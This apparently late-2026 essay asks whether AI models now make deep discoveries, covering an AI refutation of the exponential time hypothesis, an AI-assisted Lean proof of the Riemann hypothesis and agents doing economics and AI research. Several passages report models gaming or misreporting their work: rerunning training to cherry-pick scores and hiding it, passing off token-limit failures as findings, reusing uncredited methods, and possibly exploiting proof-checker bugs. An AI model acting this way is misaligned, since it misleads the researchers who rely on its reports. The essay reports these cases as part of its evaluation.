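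OpenAI's algorithm takes roughly 2^(Cn × log log n/√(log n)) steps, where n is the number of variables and C is a constant, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The factor multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows, which the hypothesis had ruled out. But it shrinks so slowly that it only halves as n goes from a million to 10^100, so the result matters for theory but has little practical use. It also gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

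Anthropic refuted the hypothesis separately. Its paper *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, writing 14 million tokens with no human input. Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) lists OpenAI's paper in its references with a first date of 17 October. Two models reaching the same result at almost the same time suggests that neither success was just luck.

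Memory and paraphrase can't easily explain this. Theorists had built hundreds if not thousands of results on the hypothesis, as Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) note in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, so nearly everything a model could have read treated it as a sensible assumption. Yudkowsky's man with a good memory would have repeated that assumption. Experts believed such conjectures partly because many of them had tried and failed to find faster algorithms. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a two-year-old draft on why people believed two related conjectures. The draft gives little reason beyond these failures, which its author admitted were not mathematical evidence.

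The algorithm has precursors. Anthropic's paper lists 92 references, including one from 2024 in which Andreas Björklund and Petteri Kaski showed that a conjecture about tensors, which are arrays of numbers, contradicts another about how fast an algorithm can be. People had already connected the two fields but had not used the connection to overturn the hypothesis. Once they saw it done, they understood it quickly. Two researchers posted simpler proofs within days, and a month later Cook (2026) described an even simpler one in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

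### How the Riemann proof works

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. It places all the non-trivial zeros on the line with real part 1/2, and so gives the best possible control over how far the count of primes can stray from its estimate, as Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*. If every power of a prime p is given the weight log p, the weights of all the prime powers up to x add up to roughly x. Each zero adds a wave to the error in this sum, and a zero with real part b makes a wave of height around x^b. When x is a trillion, a zero on the line gives a wave of about a million, while a zero with real part 0.7 would give one of about 250 million.

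Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude. His account, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. Alpöge had been trying to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided the search to the full-scale version of that setting. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

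The proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a version of the hypothesis in which finite number systems replace the whole numbers. Stepanov needed to show that an equation has few solutions. He constructed a polynomial with a repeated root at every solution, just as (x − 2)³ has the root 2 three times. A polynomial of degree D has at most D roots, counting repeats. If it has a root repeated m times at each of N solutions, then mN can't exceed D, so N is at most D/m. For example, if the degree is 1,050 and each root is repeated ten times, there are at most 105 solutions.

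It was hard to see how to apply Stepanov's method to ordinary primes, because mathematicians detect repeated roots by taking derivatives, and whole numbers have no derivatives. Alpöge and Claude instead used chains of theta lifts, a known operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift in the chain takes the place of one repetition of a root. Claude suggested using a chain of about √X lifts for primes up to X, or about a million when X is a trillion. Alpöge wrote that this would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

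According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the chain keeps a certain weighted sum over primes below about x^(1/2) throughout intervals from Y to Y^1.5, for arbitrarily large Y. A zero with real part above 1/2 would add an oscillation to the sum that eventually exceeds this bound, so no such zero exists. This also rules out zeros with real part below 1/2, because the zeta function's symmetry means that a zero with real part 0.3, for example, would need a partner with real part 0.7.

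The proof is at least partly recombination, since Stepanov's method, theta lifts and much of the rest are decades old. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told *Quanta* that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, as Torres recounts. But someone could know about theta lifts and repeated roots without realizing that a chain of theta lifts can stand in for repeated roots. Tao said in March that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. This proof has at least the new connection. It also resembles one item on Yudkowsky's own list of what deep thinkers do, inventing new ways to represent a question.

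The model's share of the credit for the idea is less clear. Alpöge, who had planned since his student days to work on the problem, chose the setting, and his account does not make clear which of them first thought of chaining the lifts. Claude had also failed without him when Anthropic asked it to prove the hypothesis earlier in 2026. All 650 ideas from its first round came to nothing, though it eventually produced a smaller new result about the zeros, which Anthropic described as extending mathematicians' ideas. The 3-SAT algorithm is better evidence than the Riemann proof of what a model can do by itself.

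### What the computer checked

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, without an ordinary paper. A small program called the kernel accepts a theorem only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the library's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independently written checkers accepted every step.

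Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that his own check of 175,187 files found no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independent program checked the full proof in less than 28 minutes.

In 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and people began to worry that a model might exploit a bug to pass the check instead of writing a valid proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that he had not seen a model do this unprompted, but he built a checker that comes with a mathematical proof that it can't accept a false theorem. That checker was among those that accepted the Riemann proof.

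The proof has been checked far more fully than it has been understood. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of AI models, rests on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2 December 2026) gives a short derivation that leaves out the hard estimate about primes. The mathematician Brian Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its discoverer did not fully understand. The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage disagreed. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), he compared Alpöge to somebody who finds a book in a vast library and takes it off the shelf for everyone to read. He later accepted that the comparison gave Alpöge too little credit, and said he didn't know how to judge the achievement.

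The book comparison fits Yudkowsky's idea of a shallow scientist, who finds things by looking in an enormous number of places, though someone still has to know where to look.

### Depth or a very large number of tries

Suppose a model has a one in ten chance of getting each step of a ten-step proof right. It needs about ten billion tries to complete the proof if it gets feedback only at the end, but about 100 if a checker confirms each correct step immediately. This is why mathematics could be like Go, where a program can also practise endlessly and use little computation to check whether it has succeeded.

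The calculation leaves out how the model found those ten steps. Lean can confirm that a model has proved a lemma (an intermediate result), but not that the lemma is useful. There are infinitely many true lemmas, and hardly any help with the Riemann hypothesis. A Go player chooses among a few hundred moves at most, whereas a mathematician can introduce any definition she likes. Any deep thinking in these proofs is therefore more likely to be in the choice of approach than in the steps that Lean checked.

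One way to tell whether a model had a good sense of direction or relied on a huge search is to check how much it searched. If a shallow thought takes 100 tokens, the 14 million tokens behind the 3-SAT algorithm amount to 140,000 thoughts, less than a quarter of the 600,000 that Yudkowsky's shallow scientist would need to replace one deep thought. A person thinking in words at 200 tokens a minute would get through 14 million tokens in about 1,170 hours, a little over half a year of full-time work. Many mathematicians have spent longer than that on a problem without solving it.

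This makes blind search an unlikely explanation, though the comparison is rough. Anthropic didn't say in its statement about the discovery how many similar runs on other problems produced nothing. The model had also practised on many problems during training, and may have learned a large stock of shallow tricks that happened to fit this one.

Five days after Alpöge's release, there was a version of the proof with only 76,000 lines, which Rubinstein's checks also confirmed. It is more than 200 times shorter, so the argument didn't need most of the original. The first proof looks like the product of a long and untidy search, but the search evidently found an argument that can be written much more briefly.

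A stronger sign of depth would be an idea that still works when the problem changes. The Riemann proof passes a mild version of this test, since it also covers the Dirichlet L-functions, a family of similar functions. A harder test would be to give a model the idea of chained theta lifts and ask for a result that nobody has connected with them. Yudkowsky's word "shallow" would fit if models can use their discoveries only where they made them, but would fit poorly if other mathematicians or models build on the new concept for years. Only weeks have passed, so nobody can know yet.

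The other gap is in posing questions. Mathematicians posed both the Riemann hypothesis and the one by Impagliazzo and Paturi. After the latter was disproved, Brunner and colleagues asked whether a weaker conjecture could support the results that had depended on it. They proved that an older conjecture, from 1990, is equivalent to a weakened form of the hypothesis and preserves the usual way of deriving such results. Yudkowsky listed working out which question to ask next as a deep ability, and the celebrated AI proofs of 2026 mostly answered questions that people had already asked. The partial result about the zeros is a small exception, since nobody had requested it.

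Yudkowsky was alarmed. In the post that Mowshowitz quotes, he called the Riemann hypothesis the one result that people had named in advance as a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He compared the news to a company announcing that it had a million tons of partly enriched uranium, which can't yet be used in a weapon but comes from a process that may soon produce uranium that can. With earlier proofs, he wrote, one could still ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to suit it. He thought this one was different because people had named it beforehand.

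In 2021 Yudkowsky had said that proving the Riemann hypothesis, unlike designing nanomachinery, offered no path to a decisive effect on the world. That is compatible with his alarm in 2026, which was about the method and not the theorem. He expected the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including building better AI. Ngo had also reported him arguing that the gap between very good theorem-proving and influencing the world is smaller than people expect. If so, a machine that proves great theorems ought to be fairly close to doing science, but Yudkowsky had placed the two further apart when he discussed nanotechnology. Williams raises the opposite possibility, that these models can solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

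The proofs don't favor Ngo or Yudkowsky on mathematics, since both expected AI to succeed at it. Yudkowsky also asked whether GPT-N was making good points that no professor had ever made, and in mathematics the answer is now yes for models trained with reinforcement learning as well as text prediction. If somebody still calls those models shallow, then shallow thinking can overturn a hypothesis that experts had relied on for 27 years, and calling a model shallow no longer helps much in predicting what it will be unable to do.

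### From theorems to economic theory

Economic theorists also prove theorems, so some of this ability should carry over directly. A theorist states what people want, what they know and what they can do, and derives what will happen. A model that can prove new results in number theory can presumably do the derivation, and Lean can check it. To use Lean, the theorist would also have to write down every assumption, including any left unstated in the published proof.

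But two correct theorems can lead to opposite advice. In one example, buyers take 100 − p units at a price of p dollars, and two firms can each make a unit for $10. If the firms compete by setting prices, each undercuts the other until the price reaches $10. If they instead choose how much to make and sell it for whatever the market will pay, the price is $40. When one firm makes 30 units, the other earns a profit of q(60 − q) by making q units, which is highest when q is 30, so together they sell 60 units.

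Lean would accept both proofs, but a regulator deciding whether the firms may merge needs to know which theorem describes those firms. The merged firm would charge $55, so the merger would raise the price by $45 under the first theorem and by $15 under the second. The regulator has to find out how the firms actually compete, and even then neither theorem may describe them well.

Number theorists have a much easier version of this problem. They have to make sure that the statement in Lean correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026) makes the same point about the 3-SAT result. Once they agree on the statement, nothing outside mathematics can make the theorem irrelevant. Economists can agree completely on what a model's assumptions mean and still doubt that they describe any real market.

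A developer could reward a language model for every economic theorem it proves and get thousands of valid results about markets that don't exist. Rewarding it for good assumptions is much harder. Economists disagree about which ones are good, and they often prefer simple false assumptions to complicated true ones because the simple ones are easier to reason with. A derivation is something "you can definitely test", in Yudkowsky's terms, but the choice of assumptions usually isn't. Ngo's professor could accept every line of GPT-N's proof and still object that firms don't behave that way, and GPT-N would then need evidence about firms to answer the objection.

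## Whether models produce new results in economics and other empirical research

Economists need empirical research to find out whether firms behave as a theorem assumes. They have to choose a question that data can answer, find or collect the data, analyse them honestly and decide whether the result is worth reporting. Since 2024, researchers have tried giving this whole job to agents, which are language models that run programs, read the output and choose their next step, sometimes for days at a time.

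### Economics papers without economists

Much of economics needs no laboratory, because governments publish the data and there are standard methods for estimating a policy's effects. In early 2026, David Yanagizawa-Drott of the University of Zurich launched Project APE, a system that writes complete policy evaluations (*An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers*, 2026). He launched it because most of the world's policies never get a rigorous evaluation. The main agent, Claude Code, proposes a question, downloads public data, writes the analysis and produces a manuscript with the files others need to repeat the work. According to the overview *Project APE*, eleven other models from seven companies rank ideas, review drafts and check code. The main agent is designed to switch to another question if it can't get the data, instead of inventing numbers.

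The papers then compete with articles from the *American Economic Review*, one of the field's leading journals, and from a sister journal on economic policy. A small Gemini model compares two papers without knowing which one a person wrote. It judges each pair in both orders, in case it favours whichever it reads first. The results go into TrueSkill, a rating system that Microsoft developed for online games, according to a catalogue entry, *Project APE*. TrueSkill gives each paper an estimated quality μ and an uncertainty σ, which shrinks as the paper plays more matches. The chance that paper A beats paper B is

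Φ((μA − μB)/√(2β² + σA² + σB²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and β allows for luck in a single match. With TrueSkill's standard β of 4.17, a paper that leads another by six points should win about 85% of the time once both ratings are precise.

These ratings measure what a Gemini model prefers after reading a manuscript. The audit that Liu and colleagues cited showed that flaws are hard to detect from the manuscript alone, so an APE paper could beat a published article and still have a wrong estimate. To check the estimate, someone would have to rerun the analysis and examine whether the places that adopted the policy were comparable with those that didn't.

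Producing so many papers can also lead to false positives, even when every test is honest. Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* describes an attempt to check 651 APE papers for p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one looks statistically significant. If none of the 651 policies had any effect and every agent ran one honest test at the usual 5% threshold, about 33 papers would still report an effect. The papers are public, so readers can at least count the ones that found no effect, which they can't do with studies that economists leave unpublished.

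Robert Novy-Marx and Mihail Velikov showed in 2025 how easy it has become to write academic papers. They used conventional programs to search company accounts for more than 30,000 possible predictors of stock returns, and kept 96 that passed a demanding series of tests. Language models then wrote three papers about each predictor, 288 in all. The three papers gave different theories of why the predictor worked, and some cited articles that don't exist. The predictors may be real discoveries, but the conventional programs found them. The language models supplied only the theories, which are weak evidence because a model that can justify one result in three ways could probably have justified the opposite result too.

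In 2024 Benjamin Manning, Kehang Zhu and John Horton had a language model propose hypotheses about social situations such as auctions and job interviews. Their system then tested the hypotheses on people simulated by language models. The auction prices were close to what economic theory predicts, but the model was inaccurate when asked to predict them directly. The system carried out all the steps of an experiment, but a simulated bidder shows only how a language model bids, and the model may have learned from textbooks how bidders ought to behave.

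Agents can evidently now produce an economics paper from start to finish, but none of these three projects establishes that a model has discovered something about a real economy. Project APE comes closest because its agents use real data and choose their own questions, but economists need to check its estimates one by one.

### Getting past reviewers

AI researchers have gone further in sending machine-written papers to human reviewers. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana submitted three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop at ICLR, a leading AI conference. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that one scored above the acceptance threshold and that Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. The withdrawn paper described a method that hadn't worked, a kind of report the workshop welcomed. The same year ACL, the leading conference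 on language processing, accepted a paper by Zochi, a system from the company Intology, into its main proceedings, though people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

Kirgis and colleagues think such acceptances reveal little, partly because reviewers often disagree. When NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same submissions, in 2014 and again in 2021, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second try. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the successes. If each paper had a one in ten chance of acceptance, 20 submissions would have an 88% chance of producing at least one acceptance.

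That arithmetic doesn't apply to Sakana, which disclosed all three submissions. Its success shows that by 2025 an agent could write a small, acceptable report of a failed experiment. This is a greater achievement than SCIgen's nonsense papers, because the agent had run the experiment it reported.

### Ideas before and after the work

Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto tried to assess the quality of the ideas alone. In 2024 they had 49 researchers propose projects on how to get better answers from language models, while a system built on Claude proposed others on the same topics. They put all the proposals into the same format and style, and 79 researchers scored them without knowing who or what had written them. The system's ideas averaged 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the human ones. However, only about 200 of every 4,000 ideas the model generated were distinct.

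Nobody had yet tried any of the ideas. In a second study, published in 2025, Si and colleagues randomly assigned 43 of them to researchers, who each spent over 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper on it. New reviewers then scored the papers. Scores fell significantly more for the machine's ideas than for the human ones on every measure, including novelty and effectiveness, and the human ideas ended with higher scores on several measures.

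With only 43 projects, the humans' final lead could be chance, but the model's early lead had clearly gone. An idea can look original because it combines things nobody has combined, and a reviewer who reads only the proposal may not see why nobody has. The human proposers seem to have had a better sense of which ideas would hold up when tested. Yudkowsky had argued that most of the work of science lies in finding a hypothesis worth testing. On this evidence, the 2024 model was better than the human proposers only at finding hypotheses that seemed worth testing before anyone tested them.

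### Clues for laboratory scientists

In the best-known successes in biology, a model explained data that people had already collected. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, which Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues published in November 2025, includes a case from the immunologist Derya Unutmaz. His group had spent months trying to explain a change in human immune cells. GPT-5 Pro read an unpublished chart, suggested a likely mechanism within minutes and proposed an experiment that supported it.

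In another case from the same collection, GPT-5 produced what looked like a new proof about a type of code. It fooled specialists for a while, but the researchers later discovered that somebody had already published the proof. The model hadn't mentioned the source. This is almost exactly like Yudkowsky's example of the man who had read the argument the day before.

Many cases fall between these two. In 2025 the microbiologist José Penadés asked Google's AI co-scientist how a family of genetic elements had spread among so many species of bacteria. His group had worked on this for years and hadn't yet published its answer, that the elements take tails from different viruses. After two days, the system ranked the same answer first. But a 2023 paper by the group already contained an important part of it, and Penadés said that all the pieces had been published in different places. Like Swanson's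 idea about fish oil, the answer was a new combination of published facts, and people had to do the experiments that showed it was right.

All these accounts come from scientists who thought the result was worth reporting. They show what a model can sometimes do, but not how many charts people gave a model without getting anything useful back.

### Two questions and six days

Kirgis and colleagues designed a test that avoids both hurried reviewers and hand-picked successes. They took the central questions of two NeurIPS 2026 submissions that had not been made public and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt, and how to control them. The other asked for a detector that would warn users of TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, when new data differed from the old. Each agent had six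 days, $3,000 for model calls, rented processors, and web access. The original authors set the budgets and then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for the conference.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

Both were plain rejections. The highest single mark was for originality, and the authors said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The problems began when the agents had to test those hypotheses. The TabPFN agent tried six approaches on small or artificial examples and gave up on all of them within 14 hours. With 110 hours left, it decided to argue that no such detector was possible. Viet Nguyen, one of the paper's authors, called this "a huge leap". The personas agent had planned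 about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five.

The agents also had AI reviewers, whose reports contained most of the criticisms that the human experts later made. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds. A person might have started again, but the agents added qualifications and scaled back their claims until the papers were honest and contained little of substance. Both runs ended with more than half the money for model calls unspent.

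The engineering went much better. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashed machines and wrote a script that reproduced every result. Nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. Seven had expected selective reporting, but Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments. Training a model on the style of harmful answers, without the harm, did not make it misbehave more widely, a small finding that interested the team behind the personas paper.

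Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders knew a machine had written the work and had already answered the question in their own way, and the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without people. These would be reasons to distrust a close decision, but this one wasn't close, and the agents' own reviewer also recommended rejection. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN test with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different program to run it, the agent did use a real example of shifting data but made most of the same mistakes. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the one it chose.

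### A training method the models had not seen

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a task in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a method for the later stages of training that would beat Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). SDPO was published too recently to be in either model's training data. In SDPO, a model is shown its failed attempt along with feedback, such as an error message, and learns to predict without the feedback what it would have predicted with it.

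Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it slowed training, and at equal training times the figure was only 15%. The part that worked seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. This may understate the model's ability, because Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research, as Kirgis and colleagues mention when explaining why they didn't test it.

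Both models overstated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. If a useless method's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its report. Sol's report left its reruns out. The agents in the other study had reported their failures scrupulously, perhaps because their task gave them no score to inflate.

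Epoch then tested newer models that had probably read about SDPO. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a method based on a partial copy of SDPO that it didn't acknowledge. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several disappointing experiments. Neither matched the original, so knowing the method wasn't enough. This counts against the view that models lack only the deep idea. It also qualifies the other study's good marks for engineering, because an agent can run experiments without trouble and still fail to make a sound method work.

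### Everyday research

Most research consists of smaller jobs than inventing a training method. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In October 2026 the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its staff (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*), but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

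One of the mistakes shows why a high score may be of little use. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, when its own settings had caused them. Everything else was in order, and a reader who saw only the write-up could easily have believed the finding.

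A second round in November had similar results. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so asking them to check themselves would not have helped much. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's standard at analysing a data centre.

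OpenAI's figures look more encouraging. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often agents finish tasks from the company's researchers without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Success also varied widely by type of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

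Researchers changed what they delegated during those months, so the agents may have improved less than the totals suggest. For example, if monitoring rose from half of the tasks to three quarters, and the rest were serving code, the average would rise from 52% to 65.5% with no improvement in the agents. OpenAI accepts that both better models and better choices of task could explain its figures.

These results don't contradict Epoch's or those of Kirgis and colleagues, because in OpenAI's case a person has already decided what to do and why. OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined tasks under direction, and said that people still choose the priorities and judge the results. The budgets also differed. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and the heaviest users reached $23,000,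 according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Kirgis and colleagues allowed $3,000 for a whole project, but their Claude agents spent less than half of that, so a larger budget alone would probably not have made them succeed.

Ngo had expected people to fill in whatever AI couldn't do, and this seems to be happening inside AI companies. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8), and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the difference. The estimate didn't come from a controlled experiment, and Anthropic kept much of the evidence confidential. If it is roughly right, agents that can't complete a research project by themselves are already speeding up research considerably.

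### Yudkowsky's forecast five years on

In a discussion with Ngo in late 2021, Yudkowsky doubted that GPT-4 or an enlarged successor would write reasonable and correct science papers. But he didn't rule out that people would find some way to get such papers out of shallow systems within five years, a period that has just ended.

In mathematics, models now write many correct papers, along with incorrect ones. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others the day after it released its results in October, The Rundown AI reports. But specialists can locate such an error, and once they do, nobody disputes it.

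In empirical research, the answer depends on how strictly "reasonable" is defined. The two papers that Kirgis and colleagues collected were correct in the narrow sense that anybody could reproduce the numbers, but the agents concluded too much from them. Six failed detectors don't show that detectors are impossible. Sakana's system had probably met the standard by 2025 if a modest, accurate report of a failed experiment is enough, but neither agent met it in 2026 if experts must judge that the paper advances its subject.

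Those two papers resemble what Yudkowsky's publication factories produce, since they cited the right literature, followed the right form and accomplished very little. He was also right that acceptance by ordinary reviewers wouldn't prove much. The most informative tests used judges who had spent months on the same question, or compared the result with that of a method already known to work.

But his forecast was about systems that only predict text, and all these agents were also trained with reinforcement learning. Their failures are therefore stronger evidence for his forecast than their successes are against it.

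### What the agents lacked

The agents in these AI experiments weren't short of data. They could make their own by running experiments, and they chose small or artificial datasets when they could have downloaded real ones. Lack of data is a more serious problem in economics. Project APE can use only what somebody has already put online, and its agent is designed to change the question when the data aren't there. Card and Krueger had to survey restaurants before New Jersey's minimum wage went up. An agent limited to downloads would have had to study something else or wait for somebody to publish the survey.

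A lack of depth explains more. Yudkowsky said that an inventor has to discard generalisations that governed her earlier answers, and sometimes her earlier questions. The agents did well until their first ideas failed and they needed to do this. They then kept the same approach and claimed less. Kirgis and colleagues call this a lack of creative problem-solving, though some of them blame poor reasoning or a tendency to get locked into a belief. The disagreement is reasonable, because an agent with any of these faults would do the next obvious thing and leave much the same record.

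*An apple picking model for AI R&D* contrasts deep contributions from people with the optimisations that AI systems have found. In a public contest to train a small GPT model as fast as possible, a new training algorithm called Muon, which came from original human research, reduced the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. In a separate task, an AI system beat the best human versions of a piece of processor code by more than 15%. The experts who had set the task thought its strategy was "similar to the current best humans, but executed better". The gain was useful, but it came from applying a known approach well rather than from inventing a new one, as Muon's did.

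Poor judgement is harder to separate from poor depth, but some mistakes seem to come from poor judgement alone. The human experts considered the personas agent's hand-picked examples one of the worst faults in its paper. The AI reviewers noticed the problem too, but listed it among many small complaints, and the agent treated them all alike. Both agents also gave most weight to the most lenient reviewing tool. An agent doesn't need a new concept to prefer the stricter of two reviewers when both have read the same weak draft, or to avoid mistaking an exhausted token budget for a discovery, as GPT-6 Astra did. People usually pick up such habits from a supervisor, which is roughly what Yudkowsky meant when he said that science passes from mentor to student.

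Developers might be able to train this judgement by using AI reviewers' verdicts as rewards, if those reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but point out that both of their papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have appeared just as accurate.

Newer models have reduced some of the limits. In 2025 the best agents completed only 0.5% of the experiments in *EXP-Bench*, a set of 461 tasks drawn from published AI papers. *ImportAI 449* (2026) reports that on a test where agents have to train small models, the best score rose from 9.9% to 23.2% in about six months. An agent in *ResearchGym* (2026) once beat the published solution from a paper that a leading conference had singled out for praise, though it couldn't do so reliably. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty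 and colleagues at METR find that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure as they improve. Epoch had to drop a task that involved making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time.

Nearly all of this progress is on tasks with a score. Where the score can mislead, stronger models may not help. SnipVote's *Agentic data science solutions often contain methodological failures* (2026) summarises a study of 220 data-analysis tasks in which most of the agents' solutions contained a basic methodological error, whichever model produced them. A common error was leakage, where information from the test data gets into the training data. Leakage tended to raise the reported accuracy, so rewarding agents for that accuracy would have taught them to make the error. An economist faces the same danger when she picks the forecasting model that best fits a recession whose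 outcome she already knows.

The main evidence that models are also beginning to supply ideas comes from inside OpenAI. Researchers there complained about the agents' judgement, and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. According to The Rundown AI, they said the company's own agent, Codex, had helped to generate key insights about pretraining for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders can't grade those insights the way Epoch graded Sol's method, and "helped to generate" could describe anything from a decisive idea to a useful conversation. Even so, one of the researchers had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in ideas.

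## Experiments that could separate the views

Soares advised Ngo and Yudkowsky to pin down specific disagreements first and leave bets for later. The two men's narrowest disagreement is whether a model that can defend known points has any resulting ability to find unknown ones. Ngo's textbook quiz couldn't have tested this, because every answer was already in the textbook. In a better experiment, the model would have to produce something missing from its training text, and its results would be compared with those of a system that can only remember and paraphrase.

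### Physics as it stood before Einstein

One way to get such questions is to train a model only on old text and ask it to make discoveries that people made later. In 2022 Aaronson wrote that his sped-up AI Einstein, given the physics of 1904, would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. This example assumed that the AI had Einstein's talent from the start. Pinker replied that AI was not heading in that direction, because developers would train a network on billions of solved physics problems and hope that it would "soak up the statistical patterns".

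At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026). The test is whether the system would arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

The cut-off year changes the task a good deal. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity is locally indistinguishable from acceleration. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers had known for half a century that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory. A model with Hassabis's cut-off would have to recognize that these were related, while one with a 1904 cut-off would first have to discover special relativity.

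If prediction leads gradually to science, larger models should get further. Yudkowsky would expect a scaled-up GPT-3 to fail. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind makes a more detailed prediction in *LLMs can't jump* (2026). He distinguishes deduction (deriving consequences from premises) and induction (generalising from many cases) from abduction (inventing a hypothesis to explain something puzzling). He thinks a language model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions but could not come up with the assumptions, because there were too few relevant measurements for induction and premises can't be deduced. Like LeCun, he thinks the remedy is a model of the physical world that draws on more than text.

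A tester could give copies of the same model increasing amounts of help. The first copy would get only the measurements. The second would also get Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a closed lift who can't tell gravity from acceleration, and the third would get his assumptions in full. If Zahavy is right, only the third copy should succeed, however large the model. On Ngo's view, larger models should need less help.

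### Machina Mirabilis and other models of the past

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has tried a small version of this in his project Machina Mirabilis. He trained GPT-1900, a model with 3.29 billion parameters, on 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text. He then trained it on physics texts and used reinforcement learning to make it reason about experiments that nineteenth-century physics can't explain. According to his model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, one version scored 0.58 on his physics evaluation, and a later one did better.

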